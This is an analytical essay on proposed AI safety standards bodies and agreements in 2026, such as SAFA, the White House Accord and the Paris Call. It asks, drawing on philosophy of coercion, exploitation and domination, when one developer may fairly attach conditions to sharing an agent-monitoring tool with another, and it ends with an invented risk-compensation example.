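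Hassabis quickly found supporters. Fortune (2026) named Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, along with the heads of the payments company Block and the file storage company Box. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Axios reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred something stricter, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

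The government's version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Both articles draw on reporting by The Information, which cited unnamed sources.

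The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were already talking before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after his call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from people who spoke to The Information for its report of 24 September.

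| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI, on the record |
| Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would start between the end of 2026 and early 2027, without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors | Unnamed sources |
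| Whether it would test models itself, and how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre | Undecided, according to unnamed sources |
| Who may join, and on what terms | Undecided, according to unnamed sources |
| What it could do to a company that breaks its rules | No powers set out in the reports |

SAFA could therefore give A and B neutral wording for their contract, such as a common definition of a reportable incident. But most of the points that determine whether a standards body is independent are still undecided. If only the three founders vote, B would be dealing with three suppliers acting together, which could be worse for B than dealing with one.

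According to 李, the working group has also discussed possible leaders for SAFA, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached some of them. Barnes and Christiano both know the technical problems well. But METR takes part in OpenAI's pilot of embedded evaluators, and Christiano has a formal tie to OpenAI, whose models SAFA would cover, so SAFA would need a rule about when an adviser must stand aside.

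### Developers without a vote

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails. He thinks the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Large companies can harm small ones with a standard that treats everyone alike. If meeting it costs $10 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. The large developer might welcome the expense because it would keep competitors out. Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, would also struggle with a rule that requires them to monitor how people use a model or withdraw it after an incident. A company can easily do both when the model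 runs on its own servers, but they are almost impossible once thousands of people hold copies.

Defenders can reply that the rules would apply only to the most capable models. Under the reported plan, SAFA would use benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation, and 李 writes that Meta and many open-source developers are unlikely to be in the first round. A small company whose models can't do much damage would pay nothing. The worry about entry barriers remains, because SAFA's standards could later apply to any developer whose models cross the threshold. A developer that is exempt at first may also have no vote, and by the time the rules apply to it, its larger rivals will have settled them. The founders could answer much of this objection by giving developers a say before the rules bind them and by paying for tests that some developers can't afford.

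Smaller developers had a similar complaint about the government. At a White House meeting in August, officials and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the government review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders couldn't learn which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. One of her sources said that only a handful of companies attended the meeting. Smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

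Open-weight models, however, appear to fall outside the framework, so their developers avoid the delay, and Nolan notes that this could help companies that are trying to catch up. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a published test for help with biological weapons could teach people what to ask for. That justifies keeping the test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why a developer can't find out whether the framework applies to it. If B can't read the shared standard, that standard is a poor substitute even for one that A wrote.

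Zuckerberg's objection is different, because Meta is rich enough to meet almost any standard. According to 李, he and Huang had each expressed doubts about new AI regulation, and both spoke out against the proposed public-private regulator. A company that prefers to make its own decisions has an obvious reason to resist industry-wide rules, particularly if its closest competitors are designing them. The counterargument is that the other companies can't be very cautious while Meta stays out, and common rules exist to solve that problem. Zuckerberg does accept some joint commitments. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he attended the signing of an AI safety accord at the White House on 29 September and said there that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. He may object much less to checks that each company arranges for itself than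 to a body with authority over all of them.

### Should the companies govern themselves?

Some critics don't think developers should set the conditions, even if every developer gets a vote. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he could revise them once they got in its way. Amodei wants the law to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the law would cost its rivals more. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects industry to capture monitors who lack that backing, as Enron captured its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

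Part of Karpf's argument is about pay, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn that much, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if evaluators earn a fifth of it, they will soon apply to work there. Hassabis sees the same difficulty but concludes that industry must pay, because nobody else can attract the necessary talent. A compulsory levy could partly reconcile the two positions, since companies would provide the money without choosing who received it. But somebody has to compel the companies, which supports Karpf's point that the state must be involved.

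Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, makes the most direct objection to SAFA. She argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA would have no similar overseer. She wants any governing structure to be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. She is right about the comparison, because without the SEC, FINRA would be a trade association whose members could ignore any rule that became expensive.

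Supporters of SAFA can answer that the companies asked for federal oversight first and didn't get it. They can also say that refusing to start without the government would leave each company to set its own terms. Standards can also be useful before anyone enforces them, because engineers need time to find out which tests work, and Congress could later adopt the ones that do. Amodei doesn't want companies to govern themselves indefinitely either. In his November essay, which appeared after Karpf's article, he asks for legislation.

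This is a fair defence of SAFA as a temporary arrangement, but temporary bodies can reduce the pressure for permanent ones. 李 relates that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry. SAFA's founders could show that they mean it to be temporary by setting a date on which it either comes under a public regulator or closes.

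### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two agreements in the autumn of 2026 set standards that no single supplier wrote. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name President Trump prefers for AI, on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

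1. Each company sets up controls to watch what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This brings Meta and Nvidia into discussions with the three companies behind SAFA, though competition law limits what rivals may agree on at such meetings.

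The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies promised only to "aim" for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

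A could use the Accord as its condition and supply its monitor to any developer that has the four layers in place. A would then know that B had an auditor and a committee, but not how strict they were, because the standards due in January are each company's own "internal standards". The Accord settles who should check a developer but lets the developer decide most of what counts as passing, so B could set itself an easy target and pass.

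The Accord sets no legal penalty for companies that break it and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it allows that lawmakers might eventually write its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

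The government has other ways to put pressure on signers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing and the next morning made public an investigation into several of the companies. Trump then appointed him to the task force. Austin argues that the Accord works as informal permission for companies to coordinate, which the administration could withdraw if they coordinated on something it disliked, such as slowing down. If so, a powerful party could still change the terms at will, but it would be the government rather than a supplier. Officials at least don't compete with B, but they can use this power without publishing a rule or hearing an appeal.

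The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has a wider range of signers and requires less of them. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", so a company could decide that testing wasn't appropriate for a new model and still say it had kept its promise. The Call also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it would be hard for an outsider to show that a company had broken it.

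The promise of shared alerts may be the most useful part for a developer in B's position, because a warning helps even if nobody checks how the recipient behaves. The Accord does more to make a company examine itself. Neither agreement gives signers access to each other's safety tools, so a company that ignores its promises loses some reputation but nothing it needs for its work.

Several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles in December. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit outside the industry that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles after a meeting that King Charles III had called in Scotland, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. An outside author removes the suspicion that one company wrote the text to suit itself. But general principles would give A little to put in a contract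 unless someone turned them into tests.

### A public regulator

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would hand the job to the government. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. They differ in how much they demand:

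- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make models meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

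A law of the last kind could require B to monitor its agents without specifying whose monitor it must use. B could buy A's, build its own or get one from somebody else, and A would not need to attach a safety condition. But if A had the only monitor good enough to satisfy the regulator, the law might increase A's bargaining power for a time, and lawmakers might have to require A to license the monitor on fair terms.

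Open-weight and smaller developers could still complain about costs, and large companies would still lobby over the details, but they would at least be arguing about a published text before legislators whom voters can remove. The drawback is delay, since Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. None of the bills has passed, so under federal law A and B can for now choose only between voluntary standards and whatever terms they can agree on themselves.

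## When a condition is fair exchange and when it is domination

If A and B have to settle the terms themselves, B could object to those terms in three ways. It could say that A forced it to agree, which is coercion; that A took unfair advantage of it, which is exploitation; or that the deal leaves it at A's mercy, which is domination. Each objection can hold without the others. For example, B might sign freely, on generous terms, and still depend on A's goodwill for years.

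### Threats, offers and baselines

Most philosophical work on coercion goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". For Nozick, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. A robber with a gun makes a threat, and an employer with a job to fill makes an offer. Many theorists have thought that only threats coerce.

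Whether someone is "worse off" depends on what we compare their situation with, which Nozick called the baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that Nozick used two baselines, the course of events that people would normally expect and the course that morality requires. They usually agree, but Nozick invented a case in which they don't. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with an ordinary morning, this is an offer. Compared with what morality requires, it is a threat, because morality forbids him to beat the slave or own him at all. Nozick's rule was to use whichever course the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one morality requires, so the proposal is a threat.

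With A's monitor, what B has today can also differ from what B could expect, which gives three baselines.

| What A does | Compared with what B has now | Compared with what B could expect | Compared with what A owes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers B the monitor for the first time, on terms | Offer | Offer | Offer, unless A owes B the monitor |
| Lends B a hosted monitor for a six-month trial, then sets terms for continuing | Threat | Offer, since B knew the trial would end | Offer, with the same exception |
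| Publishes every version free for three years, then sets terms for the next | Offer, since B keeps the old version | Threat | Offer, unless A promised to continue |
| Demands extra terms halfway through a two-year contract | Threat | Threat | Threat |

Nozick's rule gives an odd result when A stops publishing new versions. B would prefer the free releases to continue, so under the rule A threatens B merely by ending them. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that fits this case. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer. Having released new versions for free for three years doesn't oblige A to continue. It would be different if A had encouraged B to disband its own monitoring team and rely on the releases.

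According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice among them depended on what was at issue. If the issue is whether B has a complaint against A, the most useful comparison is with what A owes B, including anything A has promised.

Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman's example is someone who offers a badly paid job while keeping the worker from finding a better one. A would be doing this if it signed exclusive contracts with every outside firm that could have built B a monitor, and then set its terms. Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce even if the person making it did nothing to cause the other's situation. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother has sex with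 him. Feinberg thought this coerces her because she can't accept the consequence of refusing. A developer is seldom in the mother's position. B can usually put off launching its agents, though this may cost it a great deal of money.

Threats can be proper. A police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon is making a threat, and so is A if it tells B to fix a leak within a week or lose the monitor. Philosophers disagree about whether to call proper threats coercion, but B has no good complaint either way. However, Kiener describes a view on which someone can act wrongly by threatening to do a thing they have every right to do, if it has no proper connection with what they demand. The example is a person who threatens to report another's crimes to the police unless the other joins a clinical trial. Similarly, A may tell the public about a flaw in B's agents, but it may not offer to keep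 quiet in exchange for a say over B's release dates. So A's right to withhold the monitor doesn't settle what it may ask for in return for sharing it.

Even if A made an improper threat, B may still be bound by the agreement. Kiener points out that a threat to break someone's windows may be serious enough to count as wrongful interference but not to invalidate a contract, and certainly not to excuse a killing. B could have a fair grievance about how A got B's signature and still be fully responsible for what B's agents do.

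### Does A owe B the monitor?

If A owed B the monitor, attaching terms to it would be like demanding payment before throwing a rope to a drowning person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) describes a view on which vulnerable people have a claim to help whatever the cause of their trouble. If they do, then on many prominent accounts of coercion, someone who has a duty to help but holds back to get paid is coercing the person in need.

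But B can avoid the danger whenever it likes by not running its agents, so it is more like someone who jumped into the water on purpose than an ordinary drowning swimmer. If careful companies always had to rescue careless ones for free, a careless company could skip the expense of building a monitor and wait to be rescued. The encyclopedia gives this moral hazard as a reason to limit what rescuers owe to people who caused their own trouble. It also describes a compromise in which the rescuer may gain something from such a person, but not as much as possible.

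The people whom B's agents might harm, however, didn't choose the risk. If A has a duty here, it probably owes it to them more than to B, and the strength of that duty depends on how bad the harm could be, how much of a burden helping would be for A, whether anyone else could help in time, and whether B will go ahead regardless. An urgent warning takes A one phone call, and nobody else may know about the danger, so A ought to give it without conditions. A hosted monitor that watches thousands of agents takes staff and computing power every year, and B could pay for it, build its own or run fewer agents, so A doesn't owe B that service for free. A spare copy of finished software is a harder case. If B is about to launch, has no decent alternative and can keep the copy safe, A has a strong reason to hand it over, though A might also protect the public by going to a regulator.

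A duty to the public would still let A set some conditions, such as requiring B to read the monitor's warnings, since the monitor protects nobody if they go unread. But while the danger continued, A couldn't withhold the monitor to obtain something that does the public no good.

### Deals that benefit both sides and are still unfair

Wertheimer argued that A's terms could be exploitative even if A owes B nothing and B is free to refuse. In his early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, a hardware store raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A customer who needs the shovel badly enough gains by paying $30, and so does the store, but the customer may have paid too much. Need alone doesn't make a deal unfair. A surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation exploits nobody, although the patient would never have agreed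 to the operation if she had been well. Likewise, A's terms aren't unfair just because B urgently needs a monitor, but they are if A uses that need to ask for too much.

An equal split of the gains is not a reliable test of whether terms demand too much. The encyclopedia's revised entry gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 per cent of the gain from the sale, yet the seller seems to be taking advantage of her. Similarly, A can't defend harsh terms by pointing out that its monitor saved B from a ruinous accident.

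Wertheimer's own answer was the price the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side was under special pressure or short of information. We can apply this standard to conditions as well as prices. Imagine five suppliers with equally good monitors. Suppose the risk of a leak would cost a supplier $3 million on average, and precautions against it would cost B $1 million. Suppliers would still ask for the precautions, because a supplier that dropped them would have to charge B $3 million more to cover the risk. Now suppose a supplier would make an extra $5 million if B delayed a product, and the delay would cost B $20 million. A supplier that insisted on the delay would lose B to one of the other four. On Wertheimer's standard, A may therefore ask for the precautions but not for the delay, even if A is the only supplier.

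Other philosophers doubt that competitive markets are a good measure of fairness. Kuyumcuoğlu notes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Ruth Sample finds the standard conservative. According to the encyclopedia, pressure also doesn't always make a price unfair, since someone who forgot her lunch can't complain that hunger makes her willing to pay more for a sandwich. A further problem with safety tools is that much of the harm from B's agents would fall on people outside the sale, so competing suppliers might drop every condition that protected those people. The standard can help us judge whether A took too much from B, but not whether B should do more for everyone else.

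Wertheimer's account explains how a condition can burden B too much. In a debate about paying everyone a basic income, the philosopher Stuart White argued that it is unfair to willingly enjoy the benefits of other people's cooperative efforts without being willing to make a "relevantly proportionate contribution" in return. This supports the reciprocity condition, since it explains why B may have to give something back, though what is proportionate for a small developer is open to argument.

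The main objection to the idea that a consensual deal can be unfair is the non-worseness claim, that if A may refuse to deal with B at all, a deal they both freely make and gain from can't be worse than no deal, provided nobody else suffers. People condemn the man who sells generators at high prices after a hurricane, but not his neighbours who stayed at home and helped nobody. The encyclopedia reports that most philosophers who write about exploitation reject the claim. It still points to a practical risk, because if critics attack A for stiff terms and ignore a developer that shares nothing, A may decide to share nothing too.

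But the claim's assumptions often fail for safety tools. A may not be entitled to refuse if the danger is great and helping requires little sacrifice. The exchange also nearly always affects other people, who benefit if the monitor catches a dangerous agent and are worse off if the contract stops B from telling them about a flaw.

A supplier might also defend itself by saying that its staff sincerely believe slowing B down is good for the world. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that one party exploits another only if it believes, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong the other party. On that view, sincerity would help A only if its staff had honestly considered how much A stood to gain from the delay.

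### Power that nobody has abused

Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett belong to a school of political philosophy called republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans in this sense take freedom to be independence from arbitrary power. Their traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave knows the master could, and so has to keep him in a good mood.

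A developer could end up in a mild version of this position. Suppose B runs all its agents under A's hosted monitor, which A can switch off whenever it chooses. A has never done so, and an outsider looking for abuses would find none. Still, B's researchers hesitate to publish criticism of A's models, and B's managers drop a product that would annoy A.

Lovett's *What counts as arbitrary power?* says that domination is usually understood as dependence on arbitrary power over others. In Lovett's fuller theory, one party also has more power than the other, and the weaker party would find it unreasonably hard to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination adds that it comes in degrees. A developer is hardly dominated if it could replace the monitor in a month, but plainly dominated if replacing it would mean shutting down its main product for a year.

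The political philosopher Robert Goodin's conditions for an exploitable dependency suggest what B could do about this. As Wertheimer's entry lists them, the relationship must be unequal, the weaker party must need what the stronger one supplies, it must depend on that particular supplier, and the supplier must have discretion over the supply. Because all four must hold, B needs to remove only one. It may be unable to change its need or A's strength, but a second source of monitors would end its dependence on A, and a firm contract would end A's discretion.

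What kind of contract is firm enough depends on what makes power arbitrary, and here republicans disagree:

- For Lovett, power is arbitrary if nothing constrains it. Clear published rules and a neutral arbitrator could be enough, even if B had no part in writing the rules.
- For Pettit in his later work, power is arbitrary if the people subject to it don't control it. B and the other recipients would need a vote or some other real share in decisions.
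- For Pettit in his earlier work, power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people subject to it. A would have to take B's interests into account, and someone would have to be able to make it do so.

If a standards body kept to its own rules but let only its three founders vote, it might satisfy Lovett while completely failing Pettit's later requirement.

Critics object that the theory implies domination is almost everywhere, because nearly anyone could interfere with somebody, and enough people acting together could interfere with anyone. Richard Arneson makes a related point about theories that explain exploitation in terms of domination. A sandwich seller controls something that a hungry customer wants and profits from the hunger, but does nothing wrong unless the price is unfair. Republicans can answer that the customer can go to another shop. That answer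 works poorly for a tool with a single supplier, so how much B should worry depends largely on how hard it would be to leave the arrangement.

The slave's situation is terrible because of what it does to a person, but B is a company and has no dignity to lose. Republicans developed their theory for citizens and workers, and it needs some adjustment before it applies to a firm worth billions. Still, people work for B, and others build their businesses on its models. If A could direct B and a dozen developers like it, A would have power over all these people, who neither elected it nor chose to be its customers. That seems a better reason to care about domination between companies than sympathy for B.

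### Conditions that reach outside the programme

American courts have dealt with a similar problem when the government attaches conditions to grants. In 2003, Congress authorised billions of dollars for organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. Organisations could not use the money to promote prostitution, and to receive it they needed a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several recipients wanted to stay neutral because they feared that declaring their opposition would offend some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes, whom they were trying to protect from infection.

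In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court voted six to two to strike down a requirement that grant recipients adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion accepts that a recipient who dislikes a condition can ordinarily turn down the money. But he distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. A separate ban on using the grant to promote prostitution already kept the money to its purpose, so he concluded that the required policy controlled speech outside the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) stresses that the policy applied to the entire organisation, not just to its federal funds.

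The Court had drawn this line in two older cases. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, it had allowed a rule against using federal family planning grants in programmes that offered abortion, because a clinic could still campaign for abortion through a separate project. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California*, it had struck down a rule that barred public broadcasters from airing any editorials if they took federal money, even editorials they paid for themselves. The government argued in 2013 that recipients could likewise set up separate affiliates to express other views. Roberts replied that an organisation can't hold a belief only while it is spending government money, and that it would look hypocritical if it expressed a different view through an affiliate the public identified with it.

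None of this binds A, because the First Amendment restricts governments. The case also concerned what an organisation must say it believes, while most safety conditions concern what a developer does. B has no constitutional right to release an untested model. The nearest equivalent to the condition in that case would be a clause requiring B to publicly endorse A's views on AI regulation.

The distinction is still useful as an analogy. One way to apply it is to ask whether a condition would affect a part of B's business where the monitor isn't running. A rule about when B may release an image generator would, while rules about guarding the monitor, keeping its logs and reading its warnings would not. Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", partly because a government can redefine its programme to include whatever it wants to demand. A could do the same by announcing that it now supplies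 a complete system of safe development, with the monitor as one component.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, saw nothing wrong with the required policy. He argued that suppressing prostitution was part of the government's strategy against AIDS, so the government could choose partners who shared that goal. Organisations that disagreed could do without the money, and he wrote that "Not every disadvantage is a coercion." Scalia's idea of relevance is much broader than the majority's, but even he said his principle wouldn't let the government demand the same pledge from defence contractors. A could use his argument to defend a broad adoption condition. If A's aim is to prevent AI disasters, and not just to sell monitors, B's release policy is relevant.

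Scalia also argued that money is fungible, so a grant for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another. The majority wanted evidence that federal grants would merely replace private spending, which Scalia called "quite naive". Engineers are fungible too. If B gets A's monitor, it can move its own monitoring team to making models more capable, and the total amount of safety work may fall. A could address this without taking charge of B's whole business by requiring B to keep its safety team the same size for the length of the contract. This condition reaches somewhat beyond the monitor, but only far enough to address the problem.

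### Six tests for a condition

These arguments suggest six things to check before calling a condition fair to the recipient.

| Criterion | What to check | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The condition protects the shared item or makes it work, and leaves the rest of B's business alone | The 2013 majority; the view that some threats have no proper connection with the demand |
| Tolerable outside option | B could refuse at the start, or leave later, without ruin | Feinberg on unacceptable consequences; Lovett on the cost of leaving |
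| Same rule for the supplier | A follows the rule it sets for B | Lovett on constraint, indirectly |
| A say in changes | A can't rewrite the terms without B or a neutral body | Pettit's later work |
| Proportionate cost | B gives up no more than it would have to in a competitive market, or than a fair contribution requires | Wertheimer; White |
| Limits on withdrawal | A can end supply only for stated reasons, with notice and an appeal | Nozick on making someone worse off; Goodin on discretion |

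The condition that the supplier must follow its own rule has the weakest philosophical support. None of these philosophers demands it, and it wouldn't make sense in some deals. For example, nobody expects a surgeon to have the operation she performs. The condition belongs here because A and B do the same kind of work, and a company that has to follow its own rule will think harder before making it absurd.

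All six criteria concern fairness to B, so a deal could meet them all and still be bad for the public. For example, A and B could agree to hide each other's accidents. Anyone using the criteria has to consider the effects on outsiders separately.

### Four invented cases

In each case, the monitor is worth $10 million a year to B. Building its own would cost B $6 million and take eight months, during which B would have to make do with open tools.

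Suppose first that A gives B a copy of the monitor on the condition that B protects it from thieves. B must keep the copy on isolated machines, let no more than 20 people use it, and report a suspected theft within a day. This costs B $1 million a year, and A treats its own copy the same way. The condition is clearly relevant and cheap, and B can walk away. The only difficulty is withdrawal. If thieves are inside B's network, A can't give three months' notice before it stops sending updates, since the updates may help them. But republicans worry about this kind of power to act instantly on suspicion. The exchange is fair if the contract lets A suspend updates at once but requires it to justify the suspension to an arbitrator within two weeks. It would stop being fair if A used "security" as a reason to have its own staff search all of B's servers.

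Even when two companies exchange the same thing, such as reports of dangerous behaviour by their agents, equal terms can disadvantage the smaller one. Suppose A is much larger than B and has thirty serious incidents a year, while B has three. If they trade one report for one report, B misses 27 warnings. B could comply with a rule that each must report every serious incident, but writing up an incident might take a tenth of B's safety staff and hardly any of A's. White's idea of a proportionate contribution would let B send a short notice at first and the details later. If B stops reporting, A may fairly stop sending routine reports, but it should still warn B about an immediate danger, for the sake of the people B's agents could hurt.

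The hardest case is the broad adoption condition. A hosts the monitor, and in return B adopts A's whole safety policy. A may rewrite the policy at any time and cut B off with a week's notice. Suppose the policy is excellent, A follows it too, and B has fewer accidents. B wasn't coerced, since it could have spent eight months building a monitor instead. It may not be exploited either, if following the policy costs it $2 million a year and saves it far more. But A still dominates B, because once B has arranged its operations around the hosted monitor, A could add a test that its own next model passes easily and B's doesn't. B wouldn't be protected by the fact that A applies the same test to itself. Anthropic's terms for its Mythos models are much narrower, since they cover only the borrowed model.

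A could repair most of this by limiting the policy to agents that the monitor watches, promising six months' notice before ending the service, and letting a neutral panel approve changes. But a new danger may require a new rule within days, and B could use its share in the panel's decision to stall. To reduce that risk, A could impose temporary rules immediately, which would lapse after 60 days unless the panel confirmed them. The condition would then be much closer to a narrow one. If A insists on covering B's release dates as well, it needs an argument like Scalia's, and that argument would be more convincing if someone other than B's competitor set the dates.

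Finally, suppose A supplies the monitor if B promises to stay out of the market for hospital software for three years. B had little interest in hospitals, so it gladly gives up perhaps $500,000 a year. The term is fixed and A has no discretion, so this isn't domination, and it is hard to call it coercion. But the promise does nothing to protect the monitor or make it work, and A goes on selling to hospitals itself. The deal mostly harms the hospitals, which have one fewer supplier to choose from and may pay more. B's consent can't make that fair to them, and competition law might forbid the deal anyway. If A believes that B's agents are too dangerous for hospitals, it can ask B to pass a stated safety test before selling there, whereas a promise to stay out applies even if B's agents turn out to be safer than A's.

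### When the criteria conflict

The number of criteria a condition meets doesn't determine whether it is fair. The hospital promise meets most of them but is indefensible. The security condition is reasonable even though A sometimes has to act without notice.

Limiting conditions to the tool being shared can conflict with safety. B's riskiest decision may be to train a much more capable model, and a condition that covers only the monitor wouldn't affect that decision. Someone who thinks the danger is extreme will want A to use whatever influence it has. But A would then be judging both how great the danger is and how much power the danger gives it over a competitor. The case for a broad condition would be considerably stronger if an outside body agreed with A's assessment.

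A condition strong enough to restrain a reckless company will tend to fail the outside-option criterion, because the company must have a lot to lose by refusing. That may be acceptable when the condition is relevant and the rules are fixed, because B then knows exactly what it must do to keep the monitor.

A supplier that keeps the right to change its terms and cut off supply at will is much harder to excuse than one that makes strict or even broad demands. A supplier may have good safety reasons for such demands, but it seldom has a good safety reason for refusing to write them down, give notice of changes or let someone else settle disputes.

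## Does conditional sharing reduce risk? Models and experiments

A's terms can be fair to B without making anyone else safer. How much they reduce the risk depends on how much B gains from speed, how much the monitor is worth to B, and how well A can check B's behaviour afterwards.

### An illustration with one recipient

The numbers in this example are invented. B can launch its agents slowly, testing each version, or fast. Without A's monitor, the probability of a disaster is 4 per cent if B goes slowly and 12 per cent if it goes fast. The monitor halves both figures. B would lose 100 in a disaster, and going fast earns it an extra *g*. B ignores harm to other people.

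Suppose *g* is 5. Without the monitor, B's expected net loss is 4 if it goes slowly (4 per cent of 100) and 7 if it goes fast (12 minus the gain of 5), so B goes slowly. If A gives the monitor away, B's expected net loss is 2 if it goes slowly and 1 if it goes fast (6 minus 5), so B speeds up. The risk rises from 4 per cent to 6 per cent even though B now has a good monitor. This effect, called risk compensation, occurs because the monitor cuts the risk added by speeding up from 8 percentage points to 4, and the resulting expected loss of 4 is less than the gain of 5.

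If A instead gives B the monitor in return for B's promise to go slowly, and can check that B keeps the promise, B loses 2 by accepting and 4 by refusing. B therefore accepts, and the risk falls to 2 per cent.

| What speed earns B (*g*) | No monitor | Free monitor | Monitor only if B goes slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Slow, 4% | Slow, 2% | Slow, 2% |
| 4 to 8 | Slow, 4% | Fast, 6% | Slow, 2% |
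| 8 to 10 | Fast, 12% | Fast, 6% | Slow, 2% |
| Above 10 | Fast, 12% | Fast, 6% | B refuses: fast, 12% |

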